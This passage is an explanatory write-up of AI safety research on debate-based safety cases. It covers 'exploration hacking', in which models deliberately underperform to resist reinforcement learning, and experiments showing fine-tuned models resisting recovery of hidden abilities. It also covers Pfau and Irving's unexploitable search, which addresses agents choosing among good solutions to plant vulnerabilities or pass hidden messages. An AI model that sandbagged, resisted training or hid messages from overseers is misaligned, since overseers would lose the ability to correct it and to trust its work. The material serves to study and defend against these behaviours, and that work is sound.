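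If a single action can cause a catastrophe, *Z* is 1 and the fourth claim fails by definition. The third claim also fails, because retraining after the first mistake would be too late. In such settings, UK AISI suggests running debates on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. It also hopes that carefully contained early systems could do useful safety research while the stakes are still low.

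### Would training have found rare dishonesty?

All of this assumes that training has corrected whatever dishonesty debate can expose. But reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that a model tries. If Bob has a decisive counterargument but uses it in only one debate in a million, it has less than a 10% chance of coming up in 100,000 training debates. Alice can then keep winning with the answer that the counterargument would have refuted. Similarly, if she lies about a rare kind of question and never tries telling the truth there, training can't reward her for being honest.

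A model might strategically change what it tries during training to influence the result. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) call this "exploration hacking" in their paper of that name. The debate sketch therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the debaters aren't giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. Developers would then only need to show that the debaters couldn't have scored much higher, without having to define or detect scheming.

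The reward curve can't provide this evidence by itself, because it levels off both when the debaters reach an equilibrium and when they hold something back. UK AISI lists several other ideas. In one, developers take many answers from a model they trust and use the best ones to estimate how much more reward was available. In another, they freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, this is evidence that the debaters weren't holding anything back. But if Bob comes from the same model and avoids the same arguments, her reward will stay high anyway. UK AISI says it doesn't know how to obtain a robust guarantee and calls this a major gap in the case.

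Jang and colleagues have since shown that models can resist training in this way. They fine-tuned models to deliberately underperform on certain biosecurity and AI research tasks, then tried to recover the hidden ability with reinforcement learning. The models resisted while still performing well on related tasks. One common training method compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens the better ones, so it has nothing to strengthen if a model makes every attempt equally bad.

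These models resisted because the researchers had trained them to, so the experiment doesn't show how often resistance would arise by itself. Jang and colleagues also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they know enough about their training. They did so more often when they picked up this information from their surroundings than when it was in their instructions.

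Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions detected the resistance, as did adding random noise to the models' weights. Fine-tuning on examples of ordinary good work quickly restored the hidden ability. Fine-tuning may be hard to use with debate, because developers may have no examples they know to be good on questions that are too hard for people to judge.

Even a perfect exploration guarantee would still depend on the accuracy of the reward. If the judge believes a particular lie, Alice loses no reward by telling it, and more exploration makes her more likely to discover it. Jang and colleagues also describe a subtler possibility, in which a model earns close to the maximum reward but tries only the solutions that suit its own preferences. A test for missing reward would not detect this.

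### Correct answers that still do harm

Many tasks, such as writing a program, have several equally good solutions, and an agent could always pick the one that makes a later attack easier. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. An agent could also use its choices to pass on hidden messages. If each of 10,000 answers has two equally good versions, the choices between them can carry 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of text. None of the answers would be wrong, so reducing the error rate to zero wouldn't prevent this.

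Pfau and Irving's remedy is to make the agent choose among good solutions unpredictably. A simple reward for variety might only teach it to vary the names of variables, so they propose a game:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some solutions "evil".
2. Alice produces a solution. If Bob's rule doesn't label it evil, she wins.
3. If the rule does label it evil, Bob wins only if he can produce a solution of similar quality that his rule accepts.

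Suppose there are four equally good solutions. Bob does best by labeling all of them evil except the one Alice chooses least often. If she never uses one of them, he leaves that one unlabeled and wins every time. If she uses all four equally often, she wins a quarter of the time, and no other strategy guarantees her more. If only one solution is vulnerable and Alice used to write it every time, she would now write it a quarter of the time. If an attack needed vulnerabilities in five particular programs, all five would be vulnerable only about once in 1,000 times.

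The general guarantee is weaker. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad solution has a good one nearby that earns a similar reward, and conclude that at least half of Alice's choices will be good. That conclusion also requires each bad solution to have a good neighbour of its own. If nine bad solutions shared one good neighbour, a uniform choice among the ten would be bad 90% of the time. The result assumes unlimited computing power. For real models, Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to rules that he can express as short prompts, which would ignore most differences that don't matter.

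A commenter thought the proposal was heading in the wrong direction because Bob, who can reverse any rule, could label all the harmless solutions evil and push a well-behaved Alice towards harmful ones. One of the proposal's authors replied that most rules have nothing to do with safety, and that Bob would have little reason to prefer the reversed ones. He thought the realistic aim was to stop Alice from pursuing the same hidden goal across many tasks. Keeping harmful choices rare altogether would require a much stronger assumption, and he doubted that it holds for hidden vulnerabilities in code.

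They also disagreed about how often debate needs this extra protection. Pfau and Irving's main example is an agent that gives sound research advice but consistently leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. The commenter argued that if people would recognise the omission once someone mentioned it, fuller advice would earn more reward. The agent would then be holding back, which an exploration guarantee is meant to detect. Unexploitable search would then be needed mainly where people couldn't recognise the harm even after a good explanation. The reply added cases where each step looks fine but the harm depends on many steps combined.

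The commenter suggested instead penalising the agent for departing from what a skilled person would have written. This discourages unusual choices whether or not anyone knows why they are harmful. But developers would need a steady supply of people good enough to imitate, and the penalty could limit the agent to human ability.

The same author described a way to test whether the game is useful. Researchers would train a model to write code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game. He would be fairly confident in the method if the rate of vulnerabilities returned to normal without too much training.
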